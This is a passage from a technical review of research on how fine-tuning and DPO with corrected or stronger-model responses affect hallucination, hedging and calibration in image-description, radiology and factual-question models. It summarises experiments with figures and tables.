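A tiny probability for a whole response is also weak evidence about whether the policy would write something like it. If a model gives each token of a 100-token description a probability of 40%, the whole description has a probability of about $10^{-40}$, even if the model wrote it. When a corrector makes minimal changes, the relevant probability is that of the changed words in context. Suppose the policy would write "vase" 2% of the time where it wrote "potted plant". At $\beta=0.1$, DPO can shift the odds by a factor of billions, which is more than enough to make "vase" the more likely word. The argument is stronger when the corrector rewrites whole sentences, because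 the same factor is spread over many tokens.

The measurements support this weaker version. Yang and colleagues measured how probable 200 heavily revised responses were under the policy, and DPO alone barely changed these probabilities. On the same responses, the 7B model's average divergence from its starting point was 0.04 per token after DPO alone and 0.37 after both stages. Yet DPO alone cut the 7B model's faulty descriptions on AMBER by a third. Since the policy had hardly learned to write GPT-4V's sentences, it had probably learned to avoid its own rejected ones, and the drop in coverage fits that explanation.

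If so, the difficulty of learning off-policy text also gives some protection, because DPO does little to teach the policy to assert details whose probability it hardly raises. Fine-tuning on the corrections before DPO removes that protection.

### Fine-tuning on details that the policy cannot see

Fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the target text, including words for details too small for the vision encoder to resolve. The encoder converts pixels into a form the language model can use, and LLaVA-1.5's takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The averaging argument from the street-sign example implies that fine-tuning should teach the policy to mention such details as often as the target texts do, and to guess what they are.

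An appendix to *RLHF-V* (2023) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning seems to have taught a model unsupported confidence. The researchers fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions that GPT-4V had written from scratch. GPT-4V works at a much higher resolution and mentioned about twice as many objects as their model did. After fine-tuning, their model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before. The share of its responses with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, and the share with a false object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. More mentions give more chances for error, but if each mention had stayed as reliable as before, the share with a false object would have risen only to about 36%. The researchers concluded that training targets should match the model's abilities, and that a stronger teacher isn't always better.

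Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in OPA-DPO, where false objects became rarer and coverage rose by only one or two points. This is probably because the target texts contained few details of a kind that the policy had never mentioned before. GPT-4V's revisions kept as much of the policy's own text as possible, and the reference answers came from a dataset of responses by similar models.

This is reassuring about minimal corrections on average, but it doesn't show what happens to fine details. AMBER and Object HalBench count objects from fixed lists, without separating those an encoder can resolve from those it can't. A policy could start stating clock times it can't read, and its scores on both benchmarks would still improve if it also stopped inventing chairs.

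### Who corrects, and what they can see

Yu and colleagues had human annotators look at each image and fix the wrong parts of descriptions by Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model. The 1,400 corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

The annotators had no separate answer key, but their eyesight gave them a kind of privileged information. In the paper's example, the original description of a clock tower gives the time as 11:50, and the corrected one gives it as 15:26. If the clock's hands are too small to read at the model's resolution of 448 by 448 pixels, the pair teaches the model to prefer one confidently stated time over another, and neither response says that the clock is unreadable.

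Training gave the corrected segments five times the weight of the rest. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with false objects fell by three quarters, from 50.5% to 12.2%. But when people checked 146 responses for errors of every kind, the share with at least one error fell by only one quarter, from 74.7% to 55.5%. The two tests use partly different images and questions, but the gap suggests that measuring only false objects overstates how much these methods reduce errors overall.

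Yu and colleagues also looked at guessing from context, such as reporting a person whenever the picture shows a street. For objects typical of a scene, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate was on average 9.2 percentage points higher in that scene than across all images. For the model trained on human corrections, the difference was 1.7 points. They give no figure for Muffin before training, so it is unclear how much of the smaller difference comes from the corrections.

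One of their side experiments randomly cropped images to make the training text unsupported, since cropping can remove an object that the text still describes. Training with cropped images raised the overall share of responses with hallucinations from 55.5% to 59.6% and nearly doubled the share with wrong positions, but the share with false objects fell slightly. This is weak evidence of harm because there were only 146 test responses.

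Later methods replaced the annotators with models. In HA-DPO, also from 2023, GPT-4 corrected descriptions using written information about the picture. Its measured improvement on Object HalBench varies between studies. Yang and colleagues found almost none (55.7% to 54.0%), while *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall from 51.4% to 37.2%.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used the answer key one step earlier, to train an error detector. They gave GPT-4 a list of the labelled objects in each picture and had it mark the errors in the sentences of a model's image descriptions, with a reason and a severity score. They then trained a smaller model on these marks to detect errors without the list. They built the preference data without ground truth, by having the detector flag errors in new responses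 and a LLaVA model rewrite each response using the flags. Their training method, HSA-DPO, penalizes severe errors more heavily.

| Method | Who wrote the correction | What the corrector used | Pairs | False objects, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | People | The image | 1,400 | 50.5% → 12.2% |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 | Written information about the image | 6,000 | 55.7% → 54.0% (Yang and colleagues' test) |
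| HSA-DPO | LLaVA | The detector's list of errors | 8,000 | 46.3% → 5.3% |
| OPA-DPO, 7B | GPT-4V | The image and a reference answer | 4,800 | 55.7% → 13.0% |

The starting models and test procedures differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. But within Xiao and colleagues' study, when LLaVA rewrote responses without the detector's flags, the trained model still named false objects in 42.1% of descriptions, so most of the benefit came from knowing where the errors were.

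HSA-DPO is also relevant to the off-policy argument. Yang and colleagues class its corrections as off-policy, yet 13.4% of its descriptions on AMBER were faulty, close to the 12.8% for their own 13B model, even though HSA-DPO had no fine-tuning stage. The corrections may have been easier to learn than the off-policy label suggests, because a LLaVA model wrote them for another LLaVA model.

When Xiao and colleagues trained LLaVA this way, coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.3%. The same training removed false objects from Qwen-VL-Chat's descriptions without removing many true ones. Faulty descriptions on AMBER dropped from 31.0% to 19.0%, while coverage fell only from 53.2% to 52.4%.

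### Captions more detailed than the model's vision

Two earlier studies tested more directly what happens when training text describes things a model can't see. Both used ordinary fine-tuning on captions, without preference pairs.

In *HallE-Control* (first released as HallE-Switch), Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that when they increased LLaVA's training data from 80,000 to 158,000 examples, the share of objects it mentioned that weren't in the image rose from 19.7% to 25.3%. GPT-4 had written the training captions from human-made lists of the objects in each picture, and it had not invented any. But some listed objects were so small, blurred or hidden that even people struggled to find them. Zhai and colleagues argue that a model can't connect the word for such an object to anything in the image, so it connects the word to other words instead and learns to mention the object whenever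 the surrounding text makes it plausible.

They tested this by changing the image resolution. The share of objects mentioned by a 13B LLaVA that weren't in the image fell from 21.7% at 112 pixels to 19.3% at 224 and 16.0% at 336, while the descriptions stayed about the same length. The trend fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model with sharper images would make fewer mistakes even if its training had never taught it to guess.

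Their next experiment is more relevant to confidence. They ran an object recognition system over the training pictures and put brackets around every object in the captions that the system could not detect. A 7B LLaVA trained on these captions learned to use the brackets itself, and its coverage did not suffer. On new images, 63.9% of the objects it bracketed were false, compared with 17.1% of those it left unbracketed. The model had learned to hedge the statements it was more likely to get wrong. It could do so because the brackets in training depended on how visible the objects were, which it could partly judge for itself. It may also have learned that some kinds of object, such as small tableware, are often bracketed, which would be useful too.

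*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) instead removes details that the model can't reliably see. Its method, KnowAda, turns each caption into questions and has the model answer each one several times. If more than 20% of the answers to a question are wrong, Gemini removes that detail from the caption or makes it vaguer, for instance by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". The model then trains on the edited captions.

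For a 7B LLaVA trained on human-written captions, this cut the share of statements that human judges found false from 33.4% to 17.1%. But the descriptions also shrank from 109 words to 55, and human judges found that they conveyed only 31.8% of the reference description's content, down from 48.1%.

To test how much of the gain came from choosing the right details to remove, Yanuka and colleagues repeated the procedure but removed information at random. By their automatic measure, 47.2% of statements contradicted the reference after training on full captions, 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% after removing what the model didn't know. Random removal therefore achieved more than nine tenths of the improvement. Targeted removal did better on every measure, as Yanuka and colleagues point out, but the margins are small. In this setting the model benefited mainly from shorter, less detailed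 targets, and much less from removing specifically the details it couldn't see.

This weakens the idea that unseen details are especially harmful but doesn't refute it. Random removal also takes out some unseen details, and a model trained on short captions has fewer chances to guess.

### Earlier scans that the model was never shown

Chest X-ray reports often include comparisons that a model could not make from the new image alone, however good its vision. A radiologist compares the new scan with an older one and writes that an opacity has increased or that the heart's size is unchanged. A model trained on such reports learns to write the same sentences even when it receives only the new image, as Gao's argument about imitators predicts. Ramesh and colleagues, among others, had pointed out the problem by 2022.

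Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used DPO to stop models from referring to prior exams they had made up. They had GPT-4 go through nearly 20,000 reports line by line. It kept lines that didn't depend on an earlier scan, rewrote those that partly did, and deleted those that made no sense without one. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleted "Cardiac size is unchanged". They used the edited report as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

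After training, the model wrote 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines referring to earlier scans, depending on how much weight the loss gave to the edited lines. Its clinical accuracy scores stayed about the same. The model improved even though GPT-4 caught only about 60% of these references when it edited the training reports.

The original author knew more than the policy, and GPT-4 cut the text back to what the policy's input could support. A corrector with an answer key may be tempted to do the opposite and add details the input can't support. The result shows that DPO can remove an unsupported kind of statement when the chosen responses leave it out. However, the statements removed here belonged to a category that is easy to recognize from its wording. A detail such as a clock time is harder because some images support it and others don't.

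### What fewer false objects leave out

Liu and colleagues retested the published OPA-DPO models in 2025 and found a less favourable balance of gains and losses. On Object HalBench, the 7B model's rate of faulty descriptions was only 6.4%, but its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the objects it mentions with its coverage of those in the image, was 63.3, down from 72.4 before OPA-DPO training. The model also lost a total of 11.8 points of accuracy across four general tests of visual understanding, about three per test, though it improved on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

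Liu and colleagues argue that leaving an object out is also a form of hallucination, because it amounts to treating the object as absent. Their method, which takes the chosen responses mostly from the vision model, kept coverage at 51% but left false objects in a third of descriptions. Their argument works for objects the policy can detect, but an F1 score also penalizes the policy for omitting objects it can't detect, when omission is the right response.

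The adversarial part of POPE shows more clearly how the policy decides, because it asks yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are in a picture. Half of the objects are present. After OPA-DPO, the 7B model's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. These figures imply that it said yes for about 3% of absent objects, down from about 10%, and for about 68% of present ones, down from about 80%. The model mostly just says yes less often, and its ability to tell present objects from absent ones improved slightly at best.

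A clearly worse model can even have a low hallucination rate. When Yang and colleagues raised the weight of the masked-image comparison from 0.2 to 1, the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell to 9.3%, its best result. But coverage dropped to 43.5%, and in a fifth of its descriptions the model repeated its last words or sentence without stopping.

None of the four correction methods was tested for calibration or hedging. If a model always sounds equally certain, making fewer false statements brings its tone closer to its accuracy, but readers still can't tell which of the remaining statements are guesses, or whether the model left out a dog because there was none or because it was unsure. Making this clear doesn't improve a model's score on object counts, since "possibly a dog" counts as a mention of a dog.

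The closest thing to learned abstention is a few examples in the supplement by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues asked models about things that were not in the picture, such as a girl's outfit in a photograph of a basketball. The original model described the outfit anyway, and DPO alone generally didn't change that. After both stages of OPA-DPO, the model pointed out the false premise. They don't report how often this happened. The examples also concern objects that are plainly absent, which is easier to recognize than a detail that is present but too small to read.

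## Biographies and trivia: training on facts the model does not know

Unlike a model describing a photograph, a model writing someone's biography has only the knowledge stored in its weights, and a corrector with an encyclopedia can easily add facts that the model never learned. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on biographies of this kind. Their pilot study is probably the closest experiment in text to preference training on corrections written with the answer key.

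### Biographies written with retrieved passages

Lin and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. For each of 495 people, the model wrote ten biographies from memory and ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. They then trained the model on these texts, without the passages, and had it write biographies of 183 other people. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The last two columns of the table are averages per biography.

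| Training | Target or chosen biographies | Rejected biographies | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but passages in the prompt | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning | From memory | – | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning | With passages | – | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | From memory, higher score | From memory, lower score | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
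| DPO | With passages | From memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The passages made the biographies much more accurate, but training on those biographies made the model less accurate. Fine-tuning on them lowered its score by only about two points. In DPO, the model that learned to prefer passage-based biographies scored 18 points below the model trained on pairs in which both biographies came from memory. It also made 11 more false claims and slightly fewer correct ones per biography than the model fine-tuned on the same passage-based texts. Lin and colleagues think this is probably because the passages contain information the model doesn't know, so training on them encourages it to write unfamiliar things.

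On the test people, biographies written with passages contained about 34 claims and those written from memory about 36, but after DPO the model made nearly 48, so it did not simply copy a preference for longer texts. Perhaps it learned that the winning biography has more unusual details, and then added more of them than any of its examples had. DPO with a small $\beta$ overshot similarly in the street-sign example.

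In this experiment, unlike in key-informed correction, the same model wrote both biographies in each pair, with no stronger model involved, and the chosen biography was a new text rather than a light edit of the rejected one. The two DPO models also differ in more than the novelty of the facts. Two biographies written from memory differ mainly in accuracy, but when only one is written from passages, DPO can also pick up on any trace the passages leave in the wording. Unknown facts may therefore not account for all 18 points.

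False claims in the chosen texts are a less likely explanation. By this measure, about 45% of the claims in passage-based biographies were false, compared with 61% in biographies written from memory. Fine-tuning on the ones from memory still did less harm.

Lin and colleagues did not measure hedging or calibration. A model that makes 35 false claims per biography is asserting many things without grounds, but the score doesn't show whether its wording became more confident.

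A milder version of the problem appeared in ordinary assistant training with a 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on answers written by people gave a FActScore of 44.7 on biographies, compared with 53.1 for the original model prompted with a few examples. When the model's own answers replaced the human ones for factual requests, the score was 49.5. Applying DPO for helpfulness to the model trained on human answers added 3.5 correct claims per biography, but also 8.2 false ones.

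### Unknown facts are slow to learn and harmful once learned

A biography mixes facts that a model knows with facts it doesn't. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using short questions with one answer each, such as "Where is Benedict located?" (Hubbard County). They put every question to Google's PaLM 2-S 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and 36% of the questions met that test. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

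The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them made hardly any difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the harm grew with the share of unknown facts. A simple linear formula fits the results well ($R^2=0.86$):

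$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. Learning unknown facts therefore lowers accuracy about as much as learning known ones raises it. In the worst case, where every training example was unknown, accuracy on facts the model had reliably known before training fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread, at less than half the strength, to kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning where unknown places are could make the model worse at identifying who founded a company.

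Training on facts that the model sometimes gets right had the opposite effect, with an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on facts that it always gets right. This supports John Schulman's view that fine-tuning can teach a model to use knowledge it already has. A corrector with the answer key could help in the same way when the policy half knows the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question, getting 43% right and 57% wrong at the early stopping point. The model trained with the replacements got 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also no longer fell with longer training.

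### Unfamiliar questions get the answers that unfamiliar examples had

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why this replacement works. If a model has learned nothing about the subject of a training question, it can't easily connect the question with its answer. It can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions are generally like, and it makes a blind guess based on that pattern when given another unfamiliar question. This extends the averaging argument from the street-sign example to questions that look different but are equally unfamiliar.

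They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, while the answers to familiar ones were spread evenly over A to D. The trained model still tended to pick the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C.

A second experiment used trivia questions and three training sets. The first gave the true answer to every question. The second gave "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar ones. The third had the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned at random. A model trained on the first set answered unfamiliar test questions wrongly more and more often, and one trained on the second increasingly said it didn't know. The model trained on the third set said "I don't know" about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar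 questions.

So the number of hedges in the training data matters less than whether they appear on questions the model can't answer. A corrector with the answer key removes hedges there because it can always supply the answer.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. When a right answer scored +2 and a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it learned to abstain. With those scores, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

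They also trained reward models, which predict how good a response is. When every unfamiliar response in training was correct, the reward model later rated unfamiliar responses as correct whether or not they were. This may apply to DPO too, because DPO trains the policy to act as a reward model, scoring each response by how much its probability has risen. When a corrector has the answer key and the policy doesn't, unfamiliar facts appear mostly in chosen responses. The policy might then learn to favour unfamiliar facts whether true or false, which would fit the many false claims in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

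The source of a reward model's training texts also affected the accuracy of long answers. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts by GPT-3.5 and another on texts by Llama 2 7B, the model they were improving, with both sets labelled for accuracy. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts rated answers about unfamiliar subjects far too highly. After reinforcement learning with that reward model, 53% of the facts in Llama 2 7B's biographies were true, compared with 64% when the other was used. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 54% and 80%.

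### Has the model learned to guess, or has it forgotten?

Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of errors to unrelated questions as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds. Later work suggests that much of the damage may be ordinary forgetting.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. At first the models learned only general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. When they began to learn facts about particular people, they also began making overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. Unsupported confidence can therefore arise before any fine-tuning or preference training. But the models were less confident about these people than about those in the training data. Later training could use this difference to teach hedging.

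Fine-tuning on new people then erased much of the models' knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped only partly. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the feed-forward layers, where the facts are stored, because the attention patterns used to look up those facts stayed stable.

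*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier experiment with open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. As Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Its accuracy on those facts didn't fall when the training data left out the unknown facts.

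Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model facts about invented places. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about places with codes lowered it by at most 4. This suggests that training on unknown facts does not mainly teach a general habit of answering without grounds, since the codes should then have done as much harm as the names. They conclude that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model say that Milan is in Greece too.

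This is good evidence about why models lose facts they knew. It is weaker evidence about whether they learn to answer questions they should decline. The model had answered every test question correctly before training, so a stronger habit of guessing would hardly show up. The model could also have learned that places with random codes are a special case.

Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit the loss of old facts. When they trained only the attention layers, the model kept the old facts and learned the question format, but it learned almost none of the new facts. When they instead penalized the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, it learned the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. They call the second method self-distillation, although the copy receives no extra information. Neither method trains the model to indicate when it hasn't learned a fact.

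Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of facts matters as well as the number. They trained models on four kinds of facts about invented people, including university and year of birth. When all the training examples for one kind of fact were unknown to the model, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half, even for people the model knew about. When some of the examples were known, accuracy fell slowly until unknown examples dominated, then dropped sharply. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy.

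This could be a problem for corrections, which tend to involve facts the policy hasn't learned. If a small model has learned hardly any exact dates, nearly every corrected date will be new to it. Unlike Zucchet and colleagues, Dang and colleagues found that attention changes, with models attending less to the person's name after learning unknown facts. The two groups used very different models, so both may be right.

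### Removing what the model cannot recall

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested more directly whether unknown facts in training answers affect a model's willingness to decline. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on answers to ordinary user requests. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each, and Qwen answered every question twice before fine-tuning. If Qwen couldn't consistently recall a claim, GPT-5 mini removed it from the answer. If too little remained, GPT-5 mini could write a refusal. Yanuka and colleagues used a similar approach for image captions.

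For the controlled comparison, they made three versions of the training data. All three had the same requests, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each. The factual claims in the answers were all known to the model in one version, half of them were known in another, and none were known in the third. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in the rest |
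|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three versions of the model had seen equally many refusals, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. This fits Kang and colleagues' results. When the answers contain only known facts, refusals mark the limit of the model's knowledge, but when many answers contain unknown facts, the model learns that it should usually answer even when it doesn't know. Training on half unknown claims was about as bad as training on all unknown claims, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm grew steadily with the share of unknown facts. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and the all-unknown answers had fewer claims, but it is the best evidence here that supplying unknown facts teaches a model to stop abstaining.

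Refusing more often also has drawbacks. With all recallable claims kept, the biographies contained about half as many supported claims in total as with standard fine-tuning. The model also became more likely to refuse questions that do have an answer.

Becker and colleagues also retested the fine-tuning part of Lin and colleagues' recipe, which uses the model's own answers as training targets for factual requests. It did no better than standard fine-tuning, with a FActScore of 33.4 against 34.1 on biographies. A model's own answers include errors, which training may reinforce. Becker and colleagues did not repeat the DPO experiment with retrieved passages, so this result is not evidence for or against it.

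### Do these results carry over to preference training?

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues note that their findings may also matter for methods like DPO, but leave that question to future work. When developers fine-tune on the corrections before running DPO, as Yang and colleagues did with image descriptions, the results apply directly to that first stage.

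There are two reasons to expect less harm from DPO. It can lower its loss while hardly teaching the policy the corrected facts, so the policy should also forget less. It also pulls the policy towards the reference policy, much like the penalty Kaplan and colleagues used, although this pull weakens when one kind of response is always preferred.

But Lin and colleagues' results point the other way, since their passage-based biographies did far more damage in DPO than in fine-tuning. DPO may do harm without teaching any particular unknown fact. It could teach the policy to write like someone who has looked things up, and the policy would then fill in the details itself.

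With other preference data, DPO has had no consistent effect on confidence. Chaduvula and colleagues found that standard DPO often made models less factual, raising the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8%. But Becker and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training stages, refused 9 of the 500 biographies after fine-tuning and 200 after DPO. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), preference training also increased hedging in an image model trained on pairs that another model had rated.

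### Calibration after preference training

No published experiment appears to have measured calibration before and after preference training on factual corrections written with the answer key, though a few come close.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same seven tasks. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. They argue that DPO makes models overconfident because it rewards a growing gap between two responses and never requires the probabilities to match real frequencies, but their results only partly support this.

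| Training | Calibration error, all tasks | Calibration error, trivia | Accuracy, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.255 | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.172 | 53.3% |

After DPO, the model was better calibrated than at the start but much worse calibrated than after fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, but on trivia, calibration improved even though accuracy fell slightly. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the model practised what the test measured. The target answers for trivia were the model's own correct answers, so they contained no facts that were new to it. The good result for fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on a corrector's facts would be safe.

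*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B's calibration error on 22,267 questions was 0.378 after standard DPO and 0.361 after a variant designed to limit overconfidence. This compares two training objectives. Measuring the effect of corrections written with the answer key would require comparing two sources of chosen responses.

*Forward versus Backward* (2026) comes closer to measuring a loss of doubt. Before DPO on reasoning tasks, a model recognized 67.8% of its own errors when it checked its work. After DPO, two versions recognized 44.7% and 46.3%. One explanation the study considers is that the model learned to treat its preferred kind of answer as correct, even where it should have been unsure. Lower sampling temperature is another possible explanation, so the preference pairs may not account for the whole drop.

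The closest work to the missing experiment is *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which corrects a model's stated confidence but leaves its claims unchanged. The model writes an answer and states how confident it is in each claim. Another model then lowers the confidence of the wrong claims, raises that of the right ones, and changes the reasoning about confidence to match. The revised version becomes the chosen response. These corrections can teach a model to doubt the kinds of claims it often gets wrong, without requiring it to state facts it doesn't know.

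## Answers revised by a stronger model in DPO training

Developers of general-purpose assistants also use stronger models to revise a policy's answers, often without an answer key. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares such revisions with three other ways of making preference pairs.

Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) starts with an answer sampled from the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT4-turbo, a much stronger model, receives the user's request and this answer, with instructions to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and who copies everything that needs no correction. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. After discarding revisions that changed the length too much, the researchers had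 about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 requests.

CLAIR is a milder version of correction with the answer key. GPT4-turbo revises the answers without a key, so it may leave a hedge in place when it can't answer the question either. But it can answer more questions than the 8-billion-parameter policy, so some of its corrections probably still contain facts that the policy never learned.

In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' printed example, the user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant the phrase "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. The policy writes at one point that two of the five are in Paris, and GPT4-turbo changes this to three, which the policy could have found by reading the table. The revision also sounds more certain, because it drops the policy's "I would say that" and simply calls the phrase highly relevant. It also cuts a closing question to the user. The instructions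 didn't mention confidence. A single example can't show how often this happens, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not count hedges in the pairs or in the trained model's answers.

### How the revisions compared with other pairs

The other three datasets use the same requests. In one, GPT4-turbo picks the better of two answers written by the policy. In another, the two answers come from other models, and about 80% of the chosen answers come from models weaker than the policy. In the third, "Stronger Preferred", the stronger model writes a new answer, which is used as the chosen response, and the policy's own answer is the rejected one.

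The researchers trained the policy on each dataset with DPO, fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and several other losses, including their own APO-zero and APO-down. APO-zero is meant to make the chosen response more likely, while APO-down is meant to make both responses less likely, especially the rejected one. They tested the models on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the policy scored 41.5% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table gives gains in percentage points.

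| Chosen response | Rejected response | DPO, June | DPO, August | Best method, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-turbo's revision (CLAIR) | Policy's answer | +0.55 | +5.05 | APO-zero, +7.65 |
| Policy's better answer | Policy's other answer | +4.00 | +5.20 | APO-zero, +4.65 |
| Better answer by other models | Worse answer by other models | +1.10 | +4.30 | APO-down, +2.70 |
| Stronger model's fresh answer | Policy's answer | −5.00 | −3.10 | Fine-tuning, +2.45 |

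The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap to GPT4-turbo. But each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the same questions, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. Averaged over the checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.9 points on the June questions. CLAIR with DPO lost an average of 1.7 points on the June questions but gained 2.8 on the August questions, so it is unclear whether it helps.

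Training on fresh answers by the stronger model worked much worse than training on its revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that DPO can lower its loss by using any difference between the two responses, including ones unrelated to quality. A light revision differs from the original mostly in ways that improve it, while a fresh answer also differs in wording, structure and much else. The same explanation implies that light revisions which regularly remove doubt would teach the policy to remove doubt, because there are few other differences to learn from.

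Among sizeable groups of questions, trivia improved the most, with the best CLAIR model answering 49.2% of 267 questions correctly, up from 34.3%. The revisions probably didn't supply these answers, since the training requests covered a broad range of subjects. The model may have become better at using what it already knew, as Schulman's argument predicts. It may also have become more willing to guess, and we can't distinguish the two explanations without abstention rates.

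### How the loss can fall while the correction becomes less likely

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The policy answers "1912" 60% of the time, "1910" 30%, "I don't know" 9% and the true year, "1907", 1%. The corrector changes "1912" to "1907". The table shows two possible results of training on this pair with $\beta=0.1$.

| Answer | Before | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1907" (chosen) | 1% | 40% | 0.5% |
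| "1912" (rejected) | 60% | 48% | 0.6% |
| "1910" or "I don't know" | 39% | 12% | 98.9% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In both results, the odds of "1907" against "1912" have grown fifty-fold, so the loss is the same. But in result A the policy has largely learned the true year, while in result B it gives the true year half as often as before. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a policy minimizes the DPO loss, scaling down the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor gives another policy that minimizes it, however the freed probability is spread over other responses.

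If the policy could adjust the score of each answer separately, training would still lead towards result A, since it would raise the score of "1907", lower that of "1912" and leave the rest unchanged. In a real network, the answers share parameters. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, as did another response with a similar meaning. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely.

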